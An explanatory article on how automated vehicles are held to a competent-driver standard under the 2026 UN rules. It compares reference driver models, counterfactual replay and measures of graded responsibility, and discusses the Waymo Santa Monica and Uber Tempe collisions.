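On June 24, 2026, the UN forum adopted rules for vehicles that do all the driving. These vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Countries apply one version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, through their own vehicle standards. The law firm Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global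 Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

The other version, draft UN Regulation 185, was not in force as of early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

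The new rules give manufacturers more freedom to choose the comparison than Regulation 157 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a draft of the accompanying guidance, which treats the competent driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and could use a reference driver model, an assessment of the vehicle's behavior, or both. The draft doesn't presume that any approach is better. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed similar wording in May 2026. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If it adopts the guidance in this form, two manufacturers could meet the same standard by comparing their vehicles with different drivers.

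### How a reference driver model works

The two models in Regulation 157 react quite differently when another car cuts in. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association developed the simpler one, which works like this:

1. **Perception.** The other car may drift up to 0.375 m to either side of the center of its lane, since people don't drive in perfectly straight lines. Once it drifts further, the model driver begins to perceive a cut-in.
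2. **Delay.** The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. **Braking.** The model driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is less than 2 seconds. The braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and stays there.

The Japanese model therefore either does nothing or brakes very hard. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, objected that good drivers also slow down gently when they see trouble coming, which often prevents an emergency. They proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, which later became the second model in the regulation. It uses fuzzy logic, in which the danger of a situation can take any value between 0 and 1.

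The fuzzy model first checks whether the other car is moving sideways toward the ego vehicle's path, whether the ego vehicle is catching up with that car, and whether the car will reach the path before the ego vehicle has passed. If any of these conditions fails, the model driver doesn't brake.

Otherwise, the model calculates two measures of danger. The proactive measure, $P$, describes how hard it would be to stop if the other car suddenly braked at 7 m/s². Let $v_e$ be the ego vehicle's speed, $v_o$ the other car's speed and $d$ the gap, in meters and seconds. With the regulation's reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the model calculates two distances:

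$$d_{\text{safe}} = 0.75\,v_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2\cdot 4} - \frac{v_o^2}{2\cdot 7} + 2$$

$$d_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.75\,v_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2\cdot 6} - \frac{v_o^2}{2\cdot 7}$$

Both distances resemble the RSS safe distance, but $d_{\text{safe}}$ is based on comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and $d_{\text{unsafe}}$ on the model driver's maximum of 6 m/s². The model subtracts a 2 m margin from the gap. $P$ is 0 if the result is at least $d_{\text{safe}}$ and 1 if it is at most $d_{\text{unsafe}}$. Between the two distances, $P$ falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the gap grows.

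The critical measure, $C$, describes how close the cars are to colliding if the other car keeps its present speed. It is 0 if comfortable braking is enough to avoid a collision and reaches 1 when the driver needs maximum braking. The two measures determine the braking:

$$b = \begin{cases} 4P & \text{if } C = 0\\ 4 + 2C & \text{if } C > 0 \end{cases}$$

The model driver waits out the reaction time and then builds up to this braking over a fraction of a second.

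In this example, an ego vehicle is travelling at a steady 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car travelling at 20 m/s moves into its lane. The table shows how hard each model driver would brake at different gaps, leaving out the delays.

| Gap | Fuzzy model | Japanese model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 m | None | None |
| 52 m | 2.9 m/s² | None |
| 30 m | 4.0 m/s² | None |
| 9 m | 4.0 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |
| 6 m | 5.7 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |

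The fuzzy driver model starts to slow down at a gap of about 72 m, while the Japanese driver model starts only when the gap is under 10 m. Mattas and colleagues found that this kind of anticipation greatly reduces the number of collisions that count as unpreventable. They also compared four models, including RSS, with real traffic data and concluded that the fuzzy model best distinguished preventable situations from unpreventable ones.

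### Replaying a collision with another driver

Engineers apply a reference driver to a test through counterfactual replay, in which they run the recorded scenario again with the reference driver in control. They have to decide when the reference driver takes over, what it may do, and whether the other road users can respond.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, used a version of replay to look for defects in planning software, the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's actions. The software drove through an intersection without traffic lights alongside two other vehicles. The researchers trained these vehicles by reinforcement learning and gave them varied driving styles. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by 2 seconds and tried two ways of avoiding it:

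- They searched for better settings of the same software, trying up to 100 combinations of three parameters. One of these controlled how wide an area in front of the vehicle the software paid attention to.
- If that failed, they handed control to a different driving program. At each step it considered 30 random actions and picked the one with the lowest estimated risk of a collision.

The ego vehicle had 511 collisions in 60,000 runs. Different settings would have avoided 241 of them, and the other driving program avoided another 136. The remaining 134, about a quarter of the total, counted as unavoidable. In some of these, another vehicle had left its route and driven straight at the ego vehicle.

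One of the avoidable collisions shows why testers like this method. The vehicle ahead stopped suddenly at a corner. The ego vehicle braked but then accelerated again and hit it, because the vehicle ahead was no longer in the narrow area that the software monitored. The search showed that a wider area would have prevented this collision, although Nishiyama and colleagues warn that the change could cause problems elsewhere.

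However, neither of their replacement drivers represents a careful human. They test whether the vehicle could have avoided the collision, which is a lower bar than showing that a competent driver would have avoided it. A search through 100 settings can find one that avoids a particular collision, even if nobody could have known beforehand to choose it. An engineer looking for improvements may still want to see that collision, but it is harder to call it the vehicle's fault.

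### CARS

Xiao and colleagues used replay to judge collisions from their own scenario generator, CARS, and from the three earlier generators. CARS selects one nearby vehicle as the attacker and can switch to another if the traffic changes. The attacker is controlled by a model that is first trained on recorded driving and then trained with reinforcement learning to collide with the ego vehicle.

The attacker earns points for getting closer to the ego vehicle and for hitting it, and loses points for taking too long, so the reward doesn't measure fault. The collisions are probably easier to avoid because the attacker drives more like a real car, approaching steadily enough to give a competent driver time to respond. The attacker's peak acceleration averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with 28.9 m/s² for the rule-based method Bezier-CAT.

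The researchers used three reference drivers to replay 408 collisions in scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore. They attributed a collision to the ego vehicle if the reference driver avoided it. The third reference driver brakes when the conditions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) require it.

| Result on nuScenes | Share of collisions |
| --- | --- |
| Attributable under the fuzzy model | 88.7% |
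| Attributable under the Japanese model | 79.7% |
| Attributable under RSS | 97.1% |
| Attributable under all three | 73.8% |
| Unavoidable under all three | 2.2% |

For the remaining 24%, or about 98 collisions, the verdict depends on which reference driver is used. Xiao and colleagues consider these disagreements useful for identifying borderline cases and recommend reporting them.

No model is consistently the strictest. Under RSS, the ego vehicle is at fault in more of the CARS collisions than under the Japanese model, but in fewer of the Bezier-CAT collisions. This may be because early braking helps most against an attacker that approaches steadily, while hard braking helps most against one that appears suddenly.

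Xiao and colleagues also prove that the fuzzy model's 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided. Any collision that the fuzzy driver avoids by braking is avoidable, and drivers who brake differently or steer might avoid others. The proof doesn't apply to the share that a careful human would have avoided, since the fuzzy driver may brake when a human wouldn't.

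Their method of calculating the replayed speed may weaken even the first claim. At each moment, the replay takes the speed that the tested software actually drove and subtracts the speed lost through the reference driver's braking:

$$v(t) = \max\{0,\; v_{\text{recorded}}(t) - \Delta v(t)\}$$

If the tested software also braked before the collision, the replay adds that braking to the fuzzy driver's. For example, if the software braked at 5 m/s² and the fuzzy driver brakes at 4 m/s², the replayed vehicle slows at 9 m/s², well above the model's limit of 6 m/s². The replayed vehicle might then avoid a collision that the fuzzy driver alone could not. The effect on the percentages depends on how often the tested software braked before impact.

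### What a replay can miss

Keeping the attacker's movements fixed simplifies the comparison, because only the ego vehicle's driver changes, but it ignores how real drivers respond to each other. If the ego vehicle had braked earlier, the attacker might have completed the lane change safely or abandoned it. In the replay, the attacker follows its recorded path, so it may hit a vehicle that a real driver would have avoided. A driver following close behind might also hit an ego vehicle that brakes hard, and a replay that includes only the original attacker would not show that collision.

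Nishiyama and colleagues let the other vehicles respond during the replay. This is more realistic, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A collision may disappear because the ego vehicle drove better, or because the other vehicle moved out of the way in response. The verdict therefore depends on the traffic software as well as the reference driver.

The regulation's models also assume a driver who only brakes and never steers. This matters more at a roundabout, where vehicles approach each other at an angle, than on a highway, where a driver may have little room to swerve. When Xiao and colleagues tested CARS on recordings from a German roundabout, the share of collisions attributed to the ego vehicle fell to 57.5% under the fuzzy model, 52.0% under the Japanese model, and 70.7% under RSS. Some of the collisions may have been harder for anyone to avoid, but a vehicle that should have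 steered away also counts as blameless if braking alone would not have been enough. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that their tests cover only vehicles and a single attacker at a time. Pedestrians and cyclists would need their own models.

A more serious problem for a fault rule is that a replay starts too late to detect earlier carelessness. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s past a row of parked cars, where a careful driver would drive at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 30 m to stop from 15 m/s but only about 16 m from 10 m/s. If the reference driver takes over at 15 m/s, it hits the pedestrian too, so the ego vehicle counts as not at fault even though a careful driver would have stopped in time.

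Starting earlier would help, but Nishiyama and colleagues chose a short rewind because a different driver who takes over much earlier may produce a completely different trip. The vehicle might reach the parked cars a few seconds later, after the pedestrian has crossed. A tester could not then tell whether the reference driver avoided the collision through care or luck.

### Do the models drive like careful people?

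Olleja and colleagues compared the two models from Regulation 157 with human drivers in 38 real near-crashes. In each one, another car cut in abruptly and the driver avoided it by braking. The researchers reconstructed these events from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and other sensors. They left out drivers whom the original study had recorded as distracted, since a careful driver would be paying attention.

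The researchers first removed the volunteer's braking from each recording, so that the car continued at a constant speed. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision. They then let each model take over at the point where it began to brake. This avoids giving the model credit for braking that the volunteer had done.

The Japanese model didn't react in four of the 38 events, and none of those four ended in a collision. In the other 34, it braked later than the human 27 times, with a median delay of half a second, and crashed three times. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked before the human in 28 events, five times by more than 2 seconds. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

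The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The Japanese model's delay is always 1.15 seconds, however sudden the cut-in. If a car 1.8 m wide drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s in a lane 3.5 m wide, it is about 10 cm over the line by the time the model driver can brake, compared with 1.25 m at 1.5 m/s. People tend to react faster when a situation is more urgent, and Olleja and colleagues want the models to take this into account.

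They conclude that the driver in the Japanese model is neither competent nor careful, while the driver in the fuzzy model may be too careful. An automated vehicle could therefore be excused under the Japanese model for a collision that ordinary drivers avoid, or blamed under the fuzzy model for one that even a careful driver would not have avoided. If another car drifts slightly in its lane and then swerves at least two seconds later, the fuzzy model's driver may already have slowed at the drift, which most people would ignore.

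The evidence against the Japanese model is stronger. A human avoided a collision in every event in the sample, so a model that crashes has clearly done worse. The sample can't show whether the fuzzy model avoids collisions that careful people can't, because it contains no collisions. Olleja and colleagues say that researchers should also test the models on real crashes. The volunteers weren't chosen for their skill, and two thirds of those in the sample were under 35. An expert driver might brake earlier than they did, and so be closer to the fuzzy model.

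The earlier validation by Mattas and colleagues, which favored the fuzzy model, used recordings of everyday highway driving. Even in those recordings, the model often braked for cars that never left their lanes. This suggests that its good results come partly from more caution than most human drivers would keep up for a whole trip.

### Waymo's attentive driver and the Santa Monica collision

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has its own reference driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model bases the driver's response on surprise rather than a fixed delay. The driver expects other people to behave in certain ways, notices when they don't, and reacts as the evidence builds up. Olleja and colleagues suggest that regulators consider this approach because it could address the lack of urgency in the Japanese model, but they did not test it.

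Waymo used such a comparison publicly after one of its vehicles hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

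If the model is right, the vehicle reacted much better than an attentive person would have. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it has more than five times as much at 14 mph as at 6 mph. And because the reference driver also hits the child, the collision would not be the vehicle's fault under the rule in this section. However, the company chose the benchmark itself and gave the result in its statement without the detailed reconstruction behind it.

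The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into a different question, whether the vehicle had been cautious enough given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around. A comparison that begins when the child appears can't test this, because it assumes the human driver is already traveling at the vehicle's speed.

A small difference in approach speed can determine whether there is a collision. On Waymo's figures, the vehicle braked from 17 mph to 6 mph. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped it from about 16 mph, since $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$. If 17 mph was a reasonable speed near the double-parked cars, the vehicle was not at fault, but if a careful driver would have approached at 15 mph, it was at fault for its speed, even though its reaction was excellent. To decide whether 17 mph was reasonable, a tester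 needs a model of how careful people drive before anything has gone wrong.

The regulation's two models cover only the response to a developing conflict, so they don't provide this. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticize virtual testing for concentrating on collision avoidance and propose a framework that assesses driving behavior as a whole. A tester could use such a framework to fault the vehicle for an unsuitable approach speed. But someone would then have to specify the right speed for each kind of street, which would bring back much of the rule-writing that comparison with a competent driver was supposed to avoid.

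## The view that responsibility comes in degrees

Comparing the vehicle with a competent driver still produces a yes-or-no verdict, which a 2 mph difference in approach speed could reverse in the Santa Monica collision. Some researchers would rather measure how much each road user contributed. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, describe an automated vehicle that brakes abruptly for a child who has walked onto the road, and ask who is responsible if the car behind runs into it. The child, the vehicle and the following driver all contributed. A tester who labels this collision "not the vehicle's fault" discards any evidence that the vehicle braked harder than it needed to, while one who labels it the vehicle's fault ignores what the child and the following driver did.

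If responsibility comes in degrees, the tester could record how much the vehicle contributed to a collision. Researchers have proposed several methods for calculating this degree, and these methods can give quite different numbers for the same collision.

### When an act counts as a cause

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give two examples where this test fails. In an election won 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, then by this test her throw didn't cause it to shatter, because Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway.

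They use a more permissive definition, known as actual causation, which Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. It describes a situation with variables and with equations that state how the variables depend on each other. An act is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the act. Without the act, the outcome doesn't happen, and with the act it does. The outcome must still happen with the act even if any of the variables that link the two keep the values they actually had.
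3. The act includes nothing superfluous. For example, "throwing a rock and sneezing" is not a cause of the broken bottle, because throwing the rock was enough.

By this definition, each of the 11 voters is a cause of the victory. If five of the others had voted for the loser, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining votes would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern turn the number of changes into a degree of responsibility:

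$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, and each voter for the winner in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that Chockler and Halpern wanted to capture how responsibility spreads when several people contribute to an outcome that none of them could have changed alone.

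### Two drivers and one collision

Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, neither driver is paying attention, and the cars collide. Let $A$ be 1 if the first driver keeps going and 0 if that driver stops, let $B$ be the same for the second driver, and let $C$ be 1 if the cars collide and 0 if they don't. Then $C = \min(A, B)$. Either driver could have prevented the collision by stopping, with no other change, so $k = 0$ and each driver's degree of responsibility is 1.

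Now suppose the two cars drive toward each other on a road too narrow for them to pass. If only one stops, the other hits it, so $C = \max(A, B)$. Neither driver's act is decisive unless the other driver stops, so $k = 1$ and each driver's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 at the junction and to 1 on the narrow road, so they are not shares of a whole.

Under counterfactual replay, neither driver is at fault for the collision on the narrow road, even though two careful drivers would have avoided it. If a reference driver takes over the first car and stops, the second car still hits it, so the first driver is not at fault. The same reasoning applies to the second driver. Assigning each driver a degree of responsibility of 1/2 records that both contributed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also avoids the problem, because it requires each driver to brake whatever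 the other one does.

The degree of responsibility depends on how much detail the model includes. In a simple model of the rock throwers, either throw is enough to shatter the bottle, so Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2. A more detailed model includes whose rock hit the bottle, which gives Suzy a degree of 1 and Billy a degree of 0. A tester would face the same choice of model if two cars slid toward a third and one reached it a moment before the other.

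Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what someone knew or should have known. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given that knowledge. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if nobody knows which rifle it is, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

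The distinction between responsibility and blame would be useful in a study like the crosswalk study, where the search algorithm could give the car false measurements. If the car drives on because its sensors show the pedestrian in a safe place, it may be fully responsible for the collision but bear little blame.

Neither number determines who is morally or legally at fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) note that people who judge someone causally responsible don't necessarily blame them. Beckers proposes a degree of moral responsibility for AI systems that requires both causation and awareness of the possible consequences.

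### Dividing a collision into shares

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, calculate shares that add up to 1. Their method starts from the recorded trajectory of a collision and works like this:

1. Go to one time step in the recording and choose a group of road users.
2. At that step, let the group take the actions that make a collision least likely, while everyone else repeats what they did in the recording.
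3. From the next step on, let everyone act as safely as possible, and calculate the probability of a collision.
4. Repeat this for every time step and every possible group, and add up each group's probabilities over the time steps.

The method then divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The calculation treats the road users as joining the group of safe drivers one at a time. Each one's contribution is how much the collision risk falls when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

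At the junction, the first driver to join removes all of the risk and the second removes none. On the narrow road, the first removes none and the second removes all of it. Each driver joins first in half of the orders, so the drivers' shares are equal in both cases.

| Measure | Junction (either could have prevented it) | Narrow road (both had to stop) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual replay | Both at fault | Neither at fault |
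| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Niu and colleagues' share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Niu and colleagues tested the method on three types of crash from a US government catalog, which they recreated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used the last 10 seconds before each crash and divided the road into cells as long as a vehicle and as wide as a lane. At each step a vehicle could move forward, move diagonally left or right, or stop, and its moves always succeeded.

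| Crash | Shares of responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| A car hits a pedestrian standing in the road while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with an SUV nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 |
| An SUV leaving a gas station merges into a truck's lane on a highway and hits the truck | SUV 1, truck 0 |

Most people would expect the first result, since the car could have stopped whatever the other car did. The second is more surprising, because many people would put more of the blame on a driver who makes a U-turn across someone else's path. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores traffic law and custom. They say the car and the motorcycle needed to cooperate, but also explain how either could have avoided the crash alone. The equal shares are consistent with both descriptions.

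In the third crash, the truck has no responsibility because in the model it could only drive on. If it could have braked in time, it would have shared the responsibility. The researchers' decision about what a truck on a highway can be expected to do therefore determined the result.

The method also misses early carelessness. It has everyone drive as safely as possible after the altered step, so when moves always succeed, only the step at which the collision became unavoidable affects the shares. For example, the vehicle that drives past parked cars at 15 m/s can't stop when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. If the pedestrian counts as a road user who could have stayed on the curb, the pedestrian's share is 1 and the vehicle's is 0, even though a careful driver would have been going slowly enough to stop.

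### Reducing other people's options

George and colleagues' 2023 metric, feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), measures how far one road user's move reduces the safe options of another, rather than starting from a collision. It compares that move with a *move de rigueur*, the move that others would normally expect in that situation. These expected moves have to be consistent, so that nobody collides if everyone makes them.

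Let $n_{\text{expected}}$ be the number of safe moves that road user $j$ would have if road user $i$ made the expected move, and let $n_{\text{actual}}$ be the number $j$ has after $i$'s actual move. Then

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{n_{\text{expected}} - n_{\text{actual}}}{n_{\text{expected}}}$$

The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero and limits the result to between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that $i$ left $j$ with no safe move. A negative score means that $i$ gave $j$ more room than expected, which George and colleagues call courteous.

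In their simplest example, two cars share a lane divided into cells. Each can stay where it is or move up to four cells left or right. Car 1, on the left, moves one cell toward car 2, which leaves car 2 with five safe moves. The score depends on what car 1 was expected to do:

| Expected move for car 1 | Safe moves car 2 would have had | Score for car 1's actual move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay still | 6 | 0.17 |
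| Move one cell right | 5 | 0 |
| Move two cells right | 4 | −0.25 |

If car 2 also moves one cell toward car 1, they collide. When both were expected to stay still, car 2's score is 0.25, because it reduced car 1's safe moves from four to three. Car 2 has the higher score because car 1 had fewer options to begin with.

Real vehicles don't move from cell to cell, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the metric to continuous motion. A move is now an acceleration of a given strength and direction that the road user holds for a short time. The method divides all possible accelerations into small blocks and counts a block as safe only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision. The total size of the safe blocks replaces the number of safe moves.

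In one example, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path. The pedestrian has 30% fewer safe options than if the robot had kept its speed and direction, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1. In another example, one road user slows down slightly while the one behind accelerates three times as hard and runs into it. The one behind scores 0.5 and the one in front 0.2.

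The metric helps testers exclude unavoidable collisions because the ego vehicle scores 0 if the other road user would have had no safe move whatever the ego vehicle did. But the ego vehicle also scores 0 in some cases where it clearly contributed. George and colleagues describe two road users who accelerate from opposite sides toward a third standing between them. Each would have hit the third without the other, so neither reduces the third's options any further, and both score 0. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. George and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say such cases call for a measure of group responsibility.

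A poor choice of expected move can also hide the defects that testers are looking for. The simplest choice in the 2025 paper is to assume that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. A car that never brakes for anyone would then always score 0, because it does what was expected. In scenario 2 of the crosswalk study, a car that drove steadily into the pedestrian's path would score 0 for responsibility. The tester would need an expected move that includes slowing down for people at the curb.

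### Learning shares from driving data

Another approach is to infer from recorded traffic how people divide the work of avoiding each other. George and colleagues (2025) cite two examples, by Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) and by Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024). Both use control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that keep a moving system out of unsafe states. George and colleagues say the model learns which road user should deviate more from their preferred path in a given context. For example, if drivers joining a highway usually adjust their speed more than drivers already on it, the model would assign the joining driver the larger share.

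If a model learns the expected behavior from driving data, the tester doesn't have to write it down. But the data include people's bad habits. If drivers usually give way to someone who cuts in aggressively, a model trained on their behavior may treat giving way as their duty. George and colleagues also argue that these models can't assign responsibility for past events, because they don't explicitly account for what responsibility means in philosophy, and suggest using FeAR scores in the training.

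### Questioning the vehicle's software

Two vehicles can contribute equally to identical collisions and still differ in how seriously their makers should take the failure. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) simulate a car that enters an intersection without the right of way because another car is signaling a right turn. The other car goes straight instead, and they collide. Judson and colleagues consider the first car culpable in any case, but want to determine the degree of its culpability.

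Three versions of the car were trained by reinforcement learning. The standard version was rewarded for speed and heavily penalized for crashing, the impatient version was rewarded only for speed, and the pathological version was rewarded mainly for crashing. All three entered the intersection, so we can't tell them apart from the trajectory alone.

Their tool, soid, lets an investigator ask what the car would have done if the facts had been different. It translates the car's code into a logical formula that covers every path the program could take in the situations of interest. A solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a formula, then finds the answer. The investigator can ask whether the car *might* have behaved differently in some situation within a range, or whether it *would* have behaved the same way in all of them. If the answer depends on a particular situation,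 the solver provides that situation as an example.

| Version | Did it enter? | Might it have waited if the other car's signal had been different? | Might it have waited if the other car's signal and position had been different? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | Yes | No | No |
| Pathological | Yes | No | Yes |

These answers distinguish the three cars. The standard car relied on the turn signal. The impatient car would have entered in every situation the investigator asked about, while the pathological car ignored the signal but accounted for the other car's position. An engineer would respond differently to each. The standard car might need to rely less on turn signals, whereas the other two need different training.

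Unlike a counterfactual replay, which puts a different driver in the same situation, soid keeps the driver and changes the facts. It also covers a whole range of positions at once, whereas a replay tests one. However, soid holds the surroundings fixed while the software makes its decision, so it can show that the car would have waited but not that waiting would have prevented the collision. The tool needs access to the code and assumes that the program always makes the same decision in the same situation. It doesn't produce a degree of responsibility, because Judson and colleagues leave the final judgment to the investigator.

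### Baselines and cutoffs

Critics can object that a degree of responsibility, like a yes-or-no label, still needs a baseline of normal behavior. Suppose that in the junction example one driver has a green light and the other runs a red. Chockler and Halpern's formula still gives both drivers a degree of 1, since either could have prevented the collision by stopping. The fact that drivers normally go on green has to come from outside the formula. The same objection applies to the truck in the CARLA crash and to car 1 in the lane, whose single move scored anywhere from 0.17 to −0.25.

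Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that people who agree on the definition of causation can still disagree about which model fits the world. He regards this as an advantage, because courts already have such disputes and a formal model makes clear what is in dispute. He also describes a refined definition that takes account of what is normal or typical, which could help with the green light.

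George and colleagues similarly state the expected moves openly, so anyone can replace them and recalculate the scores. They suggest using the proper responses from RSS as the expected moves. If a vehicle then departed from the proper response in a way that left other people more room, FeAR would give that departure a negative score, unlike RSS. This seems a fairer way to score a vehicle that breaks a rule to help someone, but the tester would also have to accept the response times and braking limits of RSS, which are disputed.

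Testers who must keep or discard each collision also need a cutoff, which can lead them to treat identical driving differently. At the junction, the ego vehicle's share under Niu and colleagues' method is 1/2. If a third driver could also have prevented the collision, the share falls to 1/3, although the ego vehicle drove the same way. A tester who kept only collisions with shares above 0.4 would discard the second one. FeAR scores can also depend on other people's choices. In one of the 2023 examples, a car's move toward the car ahead scores 0.7 if a third car drives on and 0.4 if that car waits.

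Defenders of this view can reply that testers don't have to discard any cases. Niu and colleagues propose ranking road users by responsibility so that people can use the ranking to make later decisions. George and colleagues (2025) suggest using high FeAR scores to flag cases in a large set of traffic recordings. Experts or automated systems could then examine the legal questions in those cases and what the road users knew and intended.

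Ranking works well for collisions that a search has already found, because engineers can start with the ones the ego vehicle contributed to most. It helps less during a search like adaptive stress testing, which needs a yes-or-no answer at every step. If the tester counts every collision as a failure, the search may return many that the vehicle barely contributed to. Otherwise, the tester has to choose a cutoff before the search begins.

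## The view that every collision should be tested, whoever is to blame

A tester who counts every collision doesn't need a fault rule or a cutoff. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued for counting them all, often with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they define a loss as any adverse outcome, including injury, death and property damage, regardless of blame. Under that definition, if a car breaks a pedestrian's leg, the injury is a loss even if the pedestrian was crossing against a red light.

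Koopman and Widen write mostly about crashes on public roads, but their argument also applies to simulators, because a tester who discards a collision loses whatever they could have learned from it about the vehicle.

Road safety also depends on people making up for each other's mistakes. A driver who sees a car approaching a red light too fast can prevent a collision by holding back. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this the responder role and think it contributes substantially to road safety. In his later essay on blame-free crashes, Koopman compares two cars that are never to blame. Other drivers keep hitting the first, while the second gets out of their way. The second car is safer, but a tester who counted only at-fault collisions would give both a perfect score.

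Koopman adds that a company has less reason to prevent crashes that it leaves out of its own safety figures. He offers no data on how companies respond, but engineers whose test results include only at-fault collisions would likewise have less reason to prevent other collisions.

A vehicle can also help create a danger for which someone else gets most of the blame. Koopman and Widen describe a case, based on a real crash, in which a robotaxi turned left at night across the path of a speeding car. Its software predicted that the other car would turn off the road, as a lane marking required. When the car went straight instead, the robotaxi stopped in front of it and the two collided. The company said the other driver was more at fault, which may be legally correct. But the robotaxi could have waited for the car to pass, and stopping in its path was a poor response.

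### Defensive driving as a requirement

"Drive defensively" is too vague to test. Koopman and Widen make it more specific by listing mistakes that the software should expect from other people: speeding, rolling through stop signs, using the wrong lane, entering a junction just after the light turns red, and crossing the road outside a crosswalk. A tester could build scenarios around each mistake and require the ego vehicle to avoid a collision whenever physically possible. Koopman and Widen also want designers to consider what might happen after an emergency stop, since another car could hit the stationary vehicle.

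Some of the proposed requirements don't depend on the risk of a collision. For example, a vehicle might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, even if the software calculates that there is no danger.

Drivers already have a similar duty toward pedestrians. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) calls this duty asymmetrical and says drivers should proceed cautiously, anticipating behavior that makes an accident more likely. The duty to evade in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is narrower because it starts only when another road user has failed to respond properly, and a defensive driver would often have slowed down before then.

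### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Uber had installed its own driving software in the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency.

The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Uber was probably not at fault, as Jenkins (2018) reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*. Moir had watched video from the car and thought a human driver would also have struggled to avoid someone stepping out of the shadows. According to Phoenix New Times, Tempe then played down her remarks and said it was too early to decide who was more responsible.

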